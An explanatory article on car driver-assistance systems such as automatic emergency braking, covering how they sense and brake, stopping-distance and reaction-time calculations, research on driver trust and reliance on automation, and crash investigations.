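# Driver reliance on car safety systems that act faster than people

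## How the systems work and how much time they have

Advanced driver assistance systems are sensors, software and controls that help a person drive a car. Some show a map or a speed limit, some sound an alarm, and some work the brakes or the steering without waiting for the driver. A car with these systems still needs a driver behind the wheel, who has to watch the road and remains responsible for driving safely.

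These systems are now common, at least in the United States. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision appears imminent and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. Twenty carmakers with 99% of US light-vehicle sales pledged to make it standard, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). By 2023 all 20 had it on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 8,500 pounds, and by 2026 on at least 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds. Steering assistance is less common. Among 2023 models from most of the big manufacturers, 54% could hold the centre of a lane and 68% could keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency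 that investigates transport accidents.

Drivers come to depend on these systems whether or not they mean to. This dependence is unusual because the systems can brake before the driver recognizes an emergency, so nobody can supervise them the way an instructor supervises a learner. Engineers, psychologists and regulators disagree about whether this leaves people safer or more exposed, and much of the disagreement is about how much time and distance are available in an emergency.

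### What each system does

Klingegård and Larsson, in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, sort driver assistance by whether it informs, warns, or acts. This works well if the last category is split into emergency and continuous action, because braking for two seconds in an emergency places quite different demands on the driver than steering for two hours on a highway.

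Navigation is the main informing system. It works out the car's position from satellite signals, matches it to a stored map, computes a route and gives directions. The driver makes every turn, and usually has many seconds to look at the road signs and decide whether a direction makes sense. The same map can also feed systems that act. According to the NTSB, Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control takes speed limits from a map and from a camera that reads road signs, and uses the camera's reading when they differ. It then keeps the car's speed to that limit, within a tolerance of up to 20 mph that the driver sets.

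Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead with a light, a sound or a vibration. Some versions also pulse the brakes briefly as a warning, but too weakly to slow the car usefully. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes the warning as a way to get the driver to take avoiding action at once. The draft rule text from the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, specifies a sound with a pitch of at least 800 hertz, pulsing six to twelve times a second, together with a steady red symbol. Lane departure warning uses a camera to follow the lane markings and alerts the driver when the car drifts across one with no turn signal on. Lane departure prevention adds a small steering correction or light braking.

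AEB is the main system that acts in an emergency. Its crash imminent braking function applies the brakes when the driver has done nothing, and its dynamic brake support function adds force when the driver has pressed the pedal too softly to avoid the crash. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the final rule of 2024, treats both functions and the warning as parts of a single system, and it also requires braking for pedestrians. Emergency steering, which also acts in an emergency, turns the wheels or adds to the driver's own steering to get around an obstacle.

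Adaptive cruise control works continuously, holding the speed the driver has set and slowing to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a convenience system, although most people would call it a safety feature, and the Ford manual quoted by the NTSB warns that it "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". Lane centring also works continuously, steering to keep the car in the middle of the lane, whereas lane departure prevention acts only when the car strays.

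A car that uses adaptive cruise control and lane centring together has partial automation, or Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Either system alone is Level 1. The scale counts only sustained control, so it excludes AEB, the most forceful intervention in the car, which acts only for a moment before returning control to the driver. At Level 2 the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over because, according to the standard, the system will fail to recognise some events. The system takes over watching the road only from Level 3, and then only in certain conditions.

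Level 2 and AEB are also separate systems, which drivers may not expect. In the Fords that the NTSB examined, a driver could switch AEB off and still engage BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation.

### From sensor to brakes

In one example of an emergency stop, a car is travelling at 62 mph on a dry, level road toward a stopped car in the same lane, and its driver is looking at the screen in the middle of the dashboard.

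A radar behind the front bumper sends out radio waves and times their echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the distance to an object is that speed multiplied by half the echo time. An object 146 feet away returns an echo in about 0.3 millionths of a second. Repeated measurements show how fast the distance is shrinking. A camera, normally behind the windscreen near the mirror, only receives light. It is better at showing what an object is and where it lies across the road than how far away it is, although a pair of cameras can estimate distance from the difference between their two views. The Fords had one mid-range radar, four short-range ones and a forward camera. Lidar, which times pulses of light instead of radio waves, measures distance very accurately, but in 2023 the Department of Transportation still listed high cost and heavy computing among its drawbacks.

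Software then has to identify an echo and a patch of pixels as a car, a cyclist or a shadow, and this is the main use of machine learning in these systems. In current cars the classifier is usually a neural network, a program whose internal numbers come from training on large sets of labelled road images. Nobody has managed to write good rules by hand for what a pedestrian looks like from behind, at dusk, half hidden by a van. Predicting where things will move next may also involve learning. NHTSA lists "advanced predictive models" among the techniques that manufacturers use against needless braking, a phrase that could cover both learned and hand-written models.

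The system next combines the data from several sensors into one picture, a step called fusion. The radar measures distance and speed, and the camera identifies the object and its position in the lane. When the two agree, a mistake is less likely. Fusion also helps filter radar echoes, since an echo that matches nothing in the camera image may come from a bridge or a sign.

A single detection is weak evidence, so the software tracks the object over time. It matches each new measurement to the object, updates its estimate of the object's position and speed, and works out whether the object is in the car's path. This last step can be difficult on a bend, where a car parked on the shoulder can be straight ahead for a second or two without being in the way.

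With a tracked object in the path, the software can compute how long is left:

> time to collision = gap / closing speed

At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it would reach a stationary obstacle 146 feet ahead in 1.6 seconds. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at 50 mph, the closing speed is only 12 mph and the same gap leaves more than 8 seconds. These times assume that nothing changes. A car following 20 feet behind another at exactly the same speed has no defined time to collision, because the gap is not closing, but it would be in serious danger as soon as the leading car braked. The computer therefore has to keep recalculating, because a long time to collision can become a short one very quickly.

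When the time falls below a threshold, the system responds, usually in stages. Front crash prevention systems generally issue a warning and precharge the brakes so that they take effect sooner, as Mueller explains, and most then brake if the driver does nothing. Braking also requires more confidence than a warning does that the object is a real hazard.

By this stage, fixed rules have largely replaced learned ones. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Engineers typically set the threshold as a number or formula, and they also set the operating limits. The Ford's warning and braking, for example, worked above 3 mph and responded to pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph. An engineer can read a rule for braking below a given time to collision and see what it does in every case, but has to test a trained network on a great many stopped cars to learn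 which ones it will fail to recognise.

The brake hydraulics act last. AEB uses hardware that cars already had for other purposes. Antilock brakes measure the speed of each wheel and adjust its brake pressure to keep it from locking. Electronic stability control adds sensors for the steering angle and the car's motion, and it can brake individual wheels to stop a skid whether or not the driver is pressing the pedal. In a car with stability control, AEB only needs to send the command to brake. The strength of the braking varies widely. The Department of Transportation reports that NHTSA recorded decelerations between 0.31 and 1.27 g in tests of 2017 to 2019 models. A car braking at 1 g slows by about 22 mph every second.

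### How much road a stop takes

The distance a car needs has two parts, the road it covers before the brakes work and the road it covers while they do:

> stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The NTSB calculated a stopping distance from 62 mph because the 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. The compliance date is September 2029, but NHTSA has since sought to move it to 2031. The board assumed that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force and then slow the car at 1 g, which it considers typical for a car like the Ford on a dry, level surface. At 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, the car travels 18 feet in those 0.2 seconds. It then needs another 128 feet to stop at 1 g, which slows it by 32 feet per second every second. The total is about 146 feet.

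A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 136 feet at full speed before braking, so the stop takes about 282 feet, nearly twice the distance the automatic system needs. This estimate assumes the driver brakes as hard as the system would. Some drivers brake less hard and need more distance, so dynamic brake support adds braking force when the driver doesn't press the pedal hard enough.

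Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the latest moment at which braking can still prevent a collision with something stationary. It comes out as the delay plus speed / (2 × deceleration), and at 1 g the results look like this:

| Speed | Automatic brakes, 0.2 s delay | Driver responds in 1.5 s | Driver responds in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.8 s before impact | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |
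| 45 mph | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 3.2 s |
| 62 mph | 1.6 s | 3.1 s | 3.6 s |
| 74 mph | 1.9 s | 3.4 s | 3.9 s |

The driver's figures include the same 0.2 seconds for the brakes. They also show why warnings are hard to time. To help a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 62 mph, a warning has to sound more than three seconds before impact, when many attentive drivers would still be about to brake or change lanes anyway. Automatic brakes can wait another second and a half, when there are far fewer harmless reasons for a driver not to have acted.

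Braking too late to prevent a crash is still worthwhile because, over a given distance, brakes reduce the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, rather than the speed itself. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph, roughly the speed in one of the two crashes it was investigating, would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if its AEB began braking 146 feet away, which is enough distance to stop from 62 mph. (The simple formula gives about 42 mph if we assume the car doesn't slow at all during the 0.2 seconds when the brakes build up force. It does slow a little, which probably explains some of the difference.) Driving 12 mph faster therefore raises the impact speed from zero to about 39 mph, which is a good argument against speeding in a car with AEB.

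But a rear-end collision is much less dangerous at an impact speed of 39 mph than at 74 mph. An analysis of US crash data by Doecke and others (2020), which the board draws on, put the chance of serious or fatal injury at under 1% at 39 mph and about 76% at 74 mph. These figures only illustrate the possible benefit, because between 62 mph and about 90 mph the 2024 rule requires the brakes to come on but doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The board itself calls the benefit at such speeds speculative.

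The effect is easier to demonstrate at lower speeds. Mueller recounts that in 2013 IIHS ran a Mercedes into the back of a stationary Chevrolet, once at 25 mph and once at 12 mph. The 13 mph difference was the speed reduction that the Mercedes's automatic braking had achieved on a test track. Damage fell from about $28,000 to $5,700. United Nations Regulation 152, as the Department of Transportation summarised it in 2023, covers AEB between 10 and 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph). From 38 km/h upwards, it allows a collision but sets a maximum impact speed.

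All these distances depend on grip. On a slippery road that allows only 0.5 g of braking, the braking distance from 62 mph increases from 128 feet to 257, and a system that starts at 146 feet will not stop the car in time, however quickly it reacts.

### What a driver can do in the same time

The 1.5 seconds in the example is reasonable for a driver who has mostly been watching the road. In a 2006 simulator study that the NTSB describes, Horrey and Wickens measured how drivers respond just after looking at something inside the car. Participants drove without automation. Occasionally a hazard moved into the road ahead, starting only after the driver's eyes had returned to the road and leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds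 on average and crashed more often.

The hazard never appeared while the driver was looking away, and everyone had the same view of it for the same length of time. Drivers still responded half a second later after the longer glance, presumably because they needed that long to take in the traffic scene again. According to the table, with 2.5 seconds to a stationary obstacle at 25 mph, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds can stop, but one who responds in 2 seconds cannot. At 62 mph, neither driver can avoid a crash by braking alone, but the quicker one hits the obstacle at about 41 mph and the slower one at about 55. These response times are averages. Some responses were slower, and an unusually slow response is more likely than an average one to end in a crash.

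Just noticing a hazard can take drivers less time than this. The NTSB cites experiments by Wolfe and others (2019) in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. Younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to spot a hazard with 80% accuracy, and older ones needed just under half a second. But half of the clips contained a hazard, so participants were expecting one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The rate of hazards in real driving is much closer to 1% than to half, and is probably well below 1%.

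Drivers find it especially hard to tell that a car ahead on a fast road is stopped. The main cue is looming, the growth of the car's image in the eye as the gap closes, and it becomes noticeable late. A car six feet wide takes up a little over half a degree of the view at 600 feet and a little over one degree at 300. At 62 mph a driver takes more than three seconds to cover the 300 feet between those points, and in that time the image grows by about the width of the full moon. Radar measures the closing speed directly, but it has difficulty identifying the object it has detected.

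A car traveling at 62 mph may brake automatically at the last useful moment, 1.6 seconds from a stopped car. If the driver responds in 1.5 seconds, the car has by then slowed to about 33 mph and covered about 109 of the 146 feet between them, so the driver can add almost nothing. If the car has mistakenly braked for a shadow or a sign, it has already lost nearly half its speed with other traffic behind it.

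The opposite error, in which the brakes fail to come on, is worse. If a driver who was counting on them starts to react only when they should have come on, 1.6 seconds remain before impact. Reacting takes 1.5 of those seconds, and the brakes are still building pressure when the car hits the obstacle at just under 62 mph. A driver can assess the system beforehand, and can keep watching the road so as to brake well before the system would, but has no time in the last second or two to check whether the system is right.

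## Trust, reliance and vulnerability behind the wheel

A driver who has no time to check automatic braking in the last two seconds before a possible crash has to decide beforehand how much to rely on it. Few people do this deliberately. They form an expectation from what they have heard about the system, how it has behaved so far and how dangerous the road feels. Psychologists who study automation call this expectation "trust".

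### What trust means here

The definition of trust most useful for driving comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automatic equipment. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

Vulnerability belongs in the definition because trusting someone or something means having something to lose if they fail. A person watching a demonstration of AEB from behind a barrier may firmly believe that the car will stop short of the foam dummy, but loses nothing if it doesn't, whereas a driver who holds the same belief while looking down at a phone in traffic could be badly hurt. Lee and See take this idea from research on organisations, particularly Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness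 to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party.

Lee and See depart from that definition by calling trust an attitude instead of a willingness. In their account, beliefs about a system produce an attitude, which contributes to an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver can trust lane centring but leave it off because the road is too twisty, or distrust it but use it anyway after ten hours at the wheel. So an experiment that shows a driver using a system does not by itself show that the driver trusts it.

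Reliance and compliance are both behaviours. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by looking at the dashboard screen because it has not sounded. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, since people stop responding to a warning that is usually false. Misses are most dangerous to drivers who rely on the warning, because they expect it to sound when there is a hazard and it doesn't.

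### An experiment with unhelpful alarms

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested how bad alarms affect trust and compliance. In a simulator, 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 each drove for about 27 minutes at 35 mph and met 17 events. Twelve looked slightly risky but never became dangerous, such as a large vehicle that drifted into the driver's lane and drifted back. Four began the same way but forced the driver to brake or steer. In the last, a parked vehicle suddenly pulled out.

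Sixteen drivers had no warning system, and 16 had an accurate one that sounded only for the five real hazards. The other two groups of 16 heard those five correct alarms plus 12 extra ones, so 29% of their alarms were correct. In one group, the extra alarms sounded for the 12 harmless events. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, because the driver can see what triggered them but doesn't need them. In the other group, the extra alarms were false alarms, which sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events and seemed random. Half the drivers in every group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen.

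Drivers trusted the system with unnecessary alarms more than the one with false alarms, although the two would score the same on a count of errors. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the one with false alarms. The difference between 3.8 and 3.3 is too small to mean much in groups of this size. Lees and Lee's explanation is that drivers learn how the system works from an alarm with a visible cause, even when the alarm is no use at the time.

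Compliance followed the same pattern, with drivers braking for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. The first figure overstates compliance, because the unnecessary alarms came with a vehicle close by, and many drivers braked for the vehicle even without an alarm. The four real hazards are better evidence, since all three systems sounded correctly for them. Drivers who had grown used to unnecessary alarms braked most often. Those used to false alarms braked less often, slowed less and swerved more, much like drivers with no system. When the parked vehicle pulled out at the end, neither the type of system nor the touchscreen task made a measurable difference, although each driver met only one such event.

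Reliance was harder to observe. Among drivers without the touchscreen task, those with the accurate system released the accelerator later at real hazards than those with no system, perhaps because they were waiting for the alarm. But the alarm sounded for every real hazard, so the study couldn't show whether drivers would wait for an alarm that never came, and Lees and Lee could only infer reliance from the delay. Distracted drivers first reacted sooner with any of the three warning systems, even the one with false alarms, than with no system. An accurate warning may therefore slow an attentive driver slightly and still help a distracted one. This evidence is tentative, with eight drivers in each combination of system and distraction, and a larger study is needed. The alarms were also far more frequent than on real roads, where a field test that Lees and Lee cite recorded about one per 100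 miles.

### Misuse, disuse and the work left over

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting reliance wrong, and Lee and See adopt their terms. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions don't hold, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. In a car, misuse might be expecting adaptive cruise control to stop for a parked lorry, and disuse might be switching off AEB for good after it has braked needlessly twice.

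Both errors can come from trust that does not match what the system can do, which Lee and See call poor calibration. Making drivers trust their cars more is therefore a poor goal in itself, since a driver who distrusts a bad system is right to. Drivers should also judge how far to trust each function separately, which is difficult when several functions share a radar, a camera and a dashboard but have different limits. A driver whose adaptive cruise control has slowed behind thousands of cars has learned almost nothing about whether AEB will respond to a pedestrian at night.

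Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes another problem in industrial plants, one that better calibration would not remove. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). The remaining tasks include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, which is often harder than the routine work. Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who mostly watches a screen loses the practice needed to keep that skill. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that changing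 from monitoring to controlling itself takes time.

The argument fits partial automation closely. The car takes over the easy part of motorway driving, holding the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and leaves the driver to notice the rare situations it cannot handle. The argument fits AEB less well. Braking at full force for a stopped car is among the hardest things a driver has to do, and most drivers have hardly practised it, so AEB removes very little practice. Drivers with AEB could instead lose the habit of looking ahead, which depends more on trust than on skill.

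### How trust grows when nothing happens

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People who trust a system use it, and their trust grows because their experience is mostly good. People who distrust it leave it off, so they learn nothing that could change their minds. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one driver to use the system habitually and another never to turn it on. People also check a trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

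A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this can do. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and moves a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome after each trip:

> new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the trip goes well and 0 if the system fails. If a driver's trust starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.55 after one good trip, about 0.83 after ten and about 0.98 after 30. One failure would then lower trust to 0.88, and 17 more good trips would restore it.

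Now suppose that the system always fails in one situation, such as when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped lorry, and that each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. The driver has a 97% chance of completing 30 trips without meeting the lorry. A system that handled the lorry perfectly would also produce 30 good trips, so the driver's record is very weak evidence of which system the car has. A driver who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of having the better system at just under 51%. This is consistent with the 98%, because the system does work on nearly every trip. The danger is that the driver will use the 98% to judge whether the system can handle the lorry.

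Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, tested drivers using adaptive cruise control in a simulator. The system handled every car that cut in during two drives of about 20 minutes each. At the end of a third drive, a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle, which the cruise control could not be expected to handle. Of the ten drivers with usable data, five hit the stopped vehicle, one without braking. Among the nine who braked, higher trust during the event was associated with later braking (a correlation of 0.75).

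The weak point is how Liu and colleagues measured trust. Drivers held down one paddle on the steering wheel for moderate trust and both for distrust, so touching neither counted as complete trust. A driver who was not paying attention would have registered as fully trusting and would also have braked late. The experiment also had no comparison group that skipped the two easy drives, so it cannot show how much those drives contributed.

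AEB gives drivers even less to learn from than cruise control does. Lee and See distinguish automation that people can observe without relying on it, such as a display that highlights possible targets, from automation that they can observe only by letting it act. A driver may own a car for years without AEB ever braking. The driver's trust must then rest mainly on what they have been told AEB is for and on the fact that it has never braked, which would also be true if the system were broken.

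### Comparing the illustration with a published model

The illustration is crude, but researchers use the same kind of equation. Lee and See report that, in work by Lee and Moray, a first-order model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on automation. In this model, a fault has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then fades.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted one to drivers. Trust is updated every second:

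> next trust = a × current trust + b × difficulty of the road + c

The illustration has this form, with *a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.1 for a good trip and no term for difficulty, but each step is a trip instead of a second. If *a* is below 1, trust approaches *c* / (1 − *a*) while the road stays easy. In the illustration, this value is 1. Jeevanandam and Jain add similar equations for perceived risk and mental workload. In their model, each person has a threshold for each of the three variables and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold.

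The data came from 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a simulated Level 3 car on a city route. Roadworks made parts of the route difficult. At stop signs and red lights, the participants rated their trust, their workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100. Trust typically changed slowest and perceived risk fastest. Roadworks tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk, even though the automation made no mistakes there.

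That last result differs from the illustration, where only the system's performance matters. These participants seem to have judged the car partly by how dangerous the road looked. But no failure occurred, so the study's model has no term for one and cannot show how a driver's trust would respond to it.

The model also fits drivers' past behavior better than it predicts what they do next. For 13 of the 16 participants, it correctly reproduced whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time, but it was tested on the same drive used to set its parameters. Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven participants it fitted best, set the parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them and fell to 41% and 36% for two others.

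More reliable automation can also make people pay less attention. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, gave 30 people an automated car that correctly judged whether to stop at a foggy junction 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. People trusted the more reliable versions more but were less aware of what was happening around them. Only ten people used each version. They answered on a keyboard, with the steering wheel and pedals covered, so the experiment is more informative about attention than about driving.

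### What the driver is still exposed to

Another invented example shows how a safety system changes a driver's vulnerability. Suppose a driver meets 1,000 hazards and overlooks ten of them. Without AEB, the driver crashes ten times. If AEB catches nine of the ten, one crash remains. If the driver becomes less watchful and overlooks 50 hazards, the same system leaves five crashes, five times as many as with a watchful driver but still half as many as without AEB. This assumes that AEB is no more likely to fail at the hazards the driver overlooks than at others. That may well be false in fog or low sun, which can impair both the driver's vision and the camera. Field data are needed to determine whether real drivers become less watchful, and by how much.

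Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may make a driver safer overall while making the remaining danger harder to foresee. Without AEB, all ten crashes come from the driver's own lapses, which the driver can reduce by sleeping properly, slowing down or putting the phone away. Every crash that remains with AEB also involves a system failure, which the driver can't foresee and can do little to prevent, except by watching the road as if the system were not there. AEB also exposes even an attentive driver to needless braking with a lorry close behind.

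Researchers usually measure how vulnerable drivers feel by asking for a rating, as Jeevanandam and Jain did, or by looking for physical signs such as changes in the pupils or in skin conductance. In 2022, Stapel, Gentner and Happee measured trust and perceived risk in Level 2 cars on real roads, in a study that Li and colleagues cite for its use of pupil dilation. A road study by Wilson and others (2020) also examined drivers' trust in Level 2 systems and their confusion about which mode the car was in. Measurements like these can show that a driver is calm, but researchers also have to measure how well the system is working at that moment to find out whether the calm is justified.

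### A lane display that does not change

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, came close to doing this for lane keeping assist, a camera-based steering aid. The dashboard shows whether the system has detected the lane markings. If the system loses them and the display doesn't change, a driver who relies on the display has no reason to grip the wheel more firmly.

Yang and colleagues used 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 models made by Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. For each second, they knew what the car's display showed, how hard the driver was turning the wheel, and the level of confidence in lane detection reported by a separate windscreen camera with its own software. They could not inspect the manufacturers' software, and nobody had recorded whether the lane markings were really visible. They therefore treated all three signals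 as fallible and estimated the error rate of each from how often they agreed. Medical researchers use the same method when none of several tests for a disease is definitive.

By this estimate, the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of the seconds. The display showed "not detected" in only 47% of those, with a plausible range of 34% to 62%, while the separate camera had low confidence in 80%. Honda's display did much better, at 79%, compared with 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai, but the cars drove on different roads, so this isn't a fair comparison of the brands. In half of the stretches where the separate camera had low confidence for two seconds or more, the car's display never changed. When it did change, it usually did so at once, so a driver who gets no warning at the start of a bad stretch probably won't get one later.

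A "detected" reading was correct 92% of the time, only five percentage points above the 87% of the time that the markings were perceivable anyway. A "not detected" reading was correct only 30% of the time. Drivers therefore have little reason to rely on the display when it shows "detected", and the many unneeded warnings give them a reason to ignore it when it changes to "not detected".

For 216 seconds in each hour of driving, the display showed "detected" while the separate camera had low confidence. The driver was already steering in 78% of those seconds, mostly through sharp turns at low speed, and left the steering to the car in the other 48 or so. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, the bend in the road and the model of car, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more in the three seconds after each of those 48 than after seconds when the display and the camera agreed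 that the lane was visible. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of cases, compared with 6% when the two agreed.

The hourly figures are probably too high for ordinary driving, because the recordings came from a collection chosen for difficult conditions. The sideways movement is also uncertain, because the separate camera measured it when its estimates of the lines' positions were least certain. Yang and colleagues answer that the difference was as large in daylight and on clear markings, which only partly resolves the uncertainty. They also did not find that the display had misled anyone. Once they accounted for the shape of the road, drivers' hard steering had no clear connection with what the display showed. The study is good evidence that the display is unreliable, but it does not show how many drivers rely on it.

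### A month with a system that steers

Drivers might learn how a system behaves if they had enough time with it. Most experiments last an hour or two, but in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2020) brought 42 drivers back to a moving simulator once a week for a month. The drivers overtook slower cars on a motorway at 80 km/h. On some overtakes another car was alongside or coming up fast behind, and the system acted if the driver steered toward that car. It usually sounded an alarm and stiffened the steering wheel, though the driver could still turn it with enough force. If the other car was in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and steered away by itself.

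The drivers had no system in the first week. In the second, they had the system and a two-page description of it. They began the third week with half an hour of training from an illustrated manual, and the fourth with half an hour of practical training. Each week included 168 hazardous overtakes, four per driver.

| Week | Crashes | Near-crashes | Average time to brake | Average largest steering angle |
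|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no system | 77 | 42 | 1.63 s | 6° |
| 2: system and description | 26 | 54 | 1.01 s | 10° |
| 3: system and manual training | 8 | 30 | 0.79 s | 3° |
| 4: system and practical training | 0 | 21 | 0.67 s | 2° |

Muslim and Itoh counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below one second, and a near-crash when it fell to between one and two, so their crash count includes some very close calls. Near-crashes rose in the second week largely because overtakes that would have been crashes became near-crashes. In the blind-spot scenario, for example, crashes fell from 35 to 9 and near-crashes rose from 4 to 28.

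Crashes fell by two-thirds in the second week, when drivers barely understood the system and rated their trust in it below the middle of the scale. They also turned the wheel further than before, which suggests that some were struggling against the system. So a system that can intervene on its own may protect people who neither trust it nor cooperate with it very well. The later improvement came as drivers understood the system better and steered more smoothly.

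Drivers' trust rose in the third week and fell slightly in the fourth, while their understanding kept rising. Muslim and Itoh take this as a sign that trust was becoming better calibrated, partly because the drivers' ratings also moved closer together. This is plausible, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the experiment did not independently measure how much trust the system deserved.

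The effect of the training is also unclear. All 42 drivers went through the four weeks in the same order, and no group practised without training, so more instruction always came with more experience. Even the improvement from the first week to the second may be partly due to drivers having learned what kind of hazard to expect. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

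The drivers could not see or feel a crash, so they drove on after one. Muslim and Itoh designed the study this way so that a crash would not affect later drives, but this removed the experience most likely to lower a driver's trust. They also assumed that the system was 100% reliable. The drivers spent four weeks learning to work with a system that always intervened when it should, so they never had to respond to a failure.

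## Four views of cars that act before the driver

Unlike the system in Muslim and Itoh's simulator, systems on real roads sometimes brake for no reason or fail to brake when they should. The people who build, regulate, insure and drive these cars draw very different lessons from those failures. Some want the car to act whenever the driver is too late. Others want it to help throughout the trip while the driver supervises. Critics of that arrangement answer that people are bad at supervising. Many carmakers and drivers worry that a car that brakes unexpectedly is itself a hazard. Some of these views are compatible, and several organisations hold two of them.

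### The car should act when the driver is too late

Even an attentive driver needs about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard, and every driver looks away sometimes. When a driver has just looked away at the wrong moment, good advice is no help, but automatic brakes can still work.

In January 2018, a car using partial automation was following slow traffic on an interstate in Culver City, California. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the car sped up and hit a fire truck standing at an angle across the lane. According to the NTSB's (2023) comments on the proposed US braking rule, the collision warning came half a second before the car hit the truck at 31 mph, and the driver did not react. Reacting would have made little difference, because the car was at most 23 feet from the truck when the warning came. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 2.4 seconds' notice to stop from 31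 mph, while automatic brakes need about 0.9 seconds.

The car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) never engaged, so the crash also shows the limits of AEB as a remedy. The NTSB's answer is to examine how AEB handles more kinds of obstacles, such as trucks parked at an angle.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, two months later is a clearer example. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 40 mph at night when it hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over if necessary but was not paying attention. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in AEB because its radar and the self-driving system's radar interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash and found that, with its AEB on, the car would have avoided the pedestrian or hit them at a much lower speed. Volvo had an obvious interest in that finding, but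 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, re-created the crash on a closed course and got the same result.

A car cannot always warn the driver sooner, because sometimes there is nothing to warn about until it is too late, as when another car cuts in just ahead. The NTSB also found in several investigations that visual alerts did not get drivers' attention. It therefore wants cars to give warnings, but never to delay braking to do so.

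AEB also doesn't require drivers to learn a new way of driving or remember to press a button. IIHS (2024) points out that most drivers leave crash avoidance features on because they act only when danger arises and are unobtrusive the rest of the time.

People who hold this view tend to regard delay as the main danger. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety is an alliance of consumer, health, police and insurance groups. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), objects to the proposed two-year delay to the US rule and argues that lifesaving technology "should be expedited, not deferred". In July 2024, the American Public Health Association (2024) and 33 other organisations, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several large insurers, asked NHTSA to reject the carmakers' objections outright. Insurers pay for crashes and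 provide all of IIHS's funding, so they have a financial reason to want effective automatic braking, though here their interest mostly coincides with that of everyone on the road.

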